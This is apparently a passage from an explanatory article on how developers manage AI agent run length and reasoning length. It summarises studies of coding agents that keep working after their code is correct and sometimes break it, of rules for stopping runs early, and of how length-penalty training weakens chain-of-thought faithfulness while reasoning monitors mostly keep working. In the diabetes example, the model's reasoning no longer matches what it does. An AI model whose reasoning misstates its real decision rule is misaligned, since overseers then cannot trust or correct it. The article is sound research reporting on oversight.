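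Asking the model to continue leaves its weights unchanged, so it will still tend to stop early. For the catalogue, the software can count the translations and request descriptions 13 to 40 by number, which is clearer than "Please continue." It should stop after a fixed number of requests and check that the new items are real translations. The method is largely untested on visible lists, but it is easy to test on one's own tasks. Resetting the context, which stopped one agent from wrapping up early, is a version of the same idea that uses more resources.

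### Agents that stop too late

A developer can also overcorrect, because many coding agents already work longer than necessary. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's code changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. They studied five models on SWE-bench, a set of benchmarks made from real software problems. In their main experiments, the median successful run spent 35% to 60% of its steps after the code was already correct. On the same benchmark, the median was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

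The agent spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps checking its work by running tests, writing new ones and building the project. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent then broke it and finished with a wrong one.

Some of these steps are useful, because the agent can't see the hidden tests. Its first edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that eventually reached a correct version. In the others, checking may have revealed the error. Penalizing every step would discourage useful checks too. The developer can instead save the code whenever the agent's own tests pass, so that the agent can return to that version if later edits fail.

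Stopping early is also useful when a run has no real chance of success. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that ended a run when the model declared the task impossible. It saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail, all runs use the same number of tokens, and the rule saves half the tokens of the failed runs. The rule then saves as many tokens as 20 full runs use. If it also loses three successes, it is worth using only when a finished job is worth less than the tokens of about seven runs.

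On failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A rule based on these ratings can therefore stop runs too late and miss much of the possible saving. But telling the user about the stop is still better than stopping silently, because the user learns that the job is unfinished and can decide whether to extend the budget.

### What shorter reasoning does to oversight

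Developers also read a model's reasoning to see why it gave an answer or stopped. A length penalty might remove the parts they need. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately with a hard cutoff, with a target length in the prompt, and with the group comparison from *Kimi k1.5*. They tested the target-length models at three targets, which gave 15 combinations in all.

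They measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Another model makes the predictions with and without access to the reasoning, and the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct predictions. If the reasoning raises that share from 70% to 79%, the score is 30%.

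The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. With a target length, Olmo3-7B's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. Under the group comparison, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter, but its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in answer consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

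A test on diabetes records shows this inconsistency. The original Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else. After training with a target length, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for those patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, so someone who read only the reasoning would have expected the model to follow a rule that it no longer followed reliably.

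Monitorability held up better. A monitor reads only the reasoning and tries to detect whether something added to the prompt, such as the user's political views or a colleague's wrong diagnosis, changed the answer. The trained models mostly mentioned these influences about as often as the originals did. These mentions may have survived when longer explanations didn't because they need only one sentence. Monitorability fell under very heavy compression, and the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become, not on its final length.

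The main comparisons are with the original models, so some of the inconsistency may come from the additional maths training rather than the length penalty. A developer who has a copy trained without the penalty can separate the two effects by asking each copy the same questions ten times and comparing how consistent the answers are.
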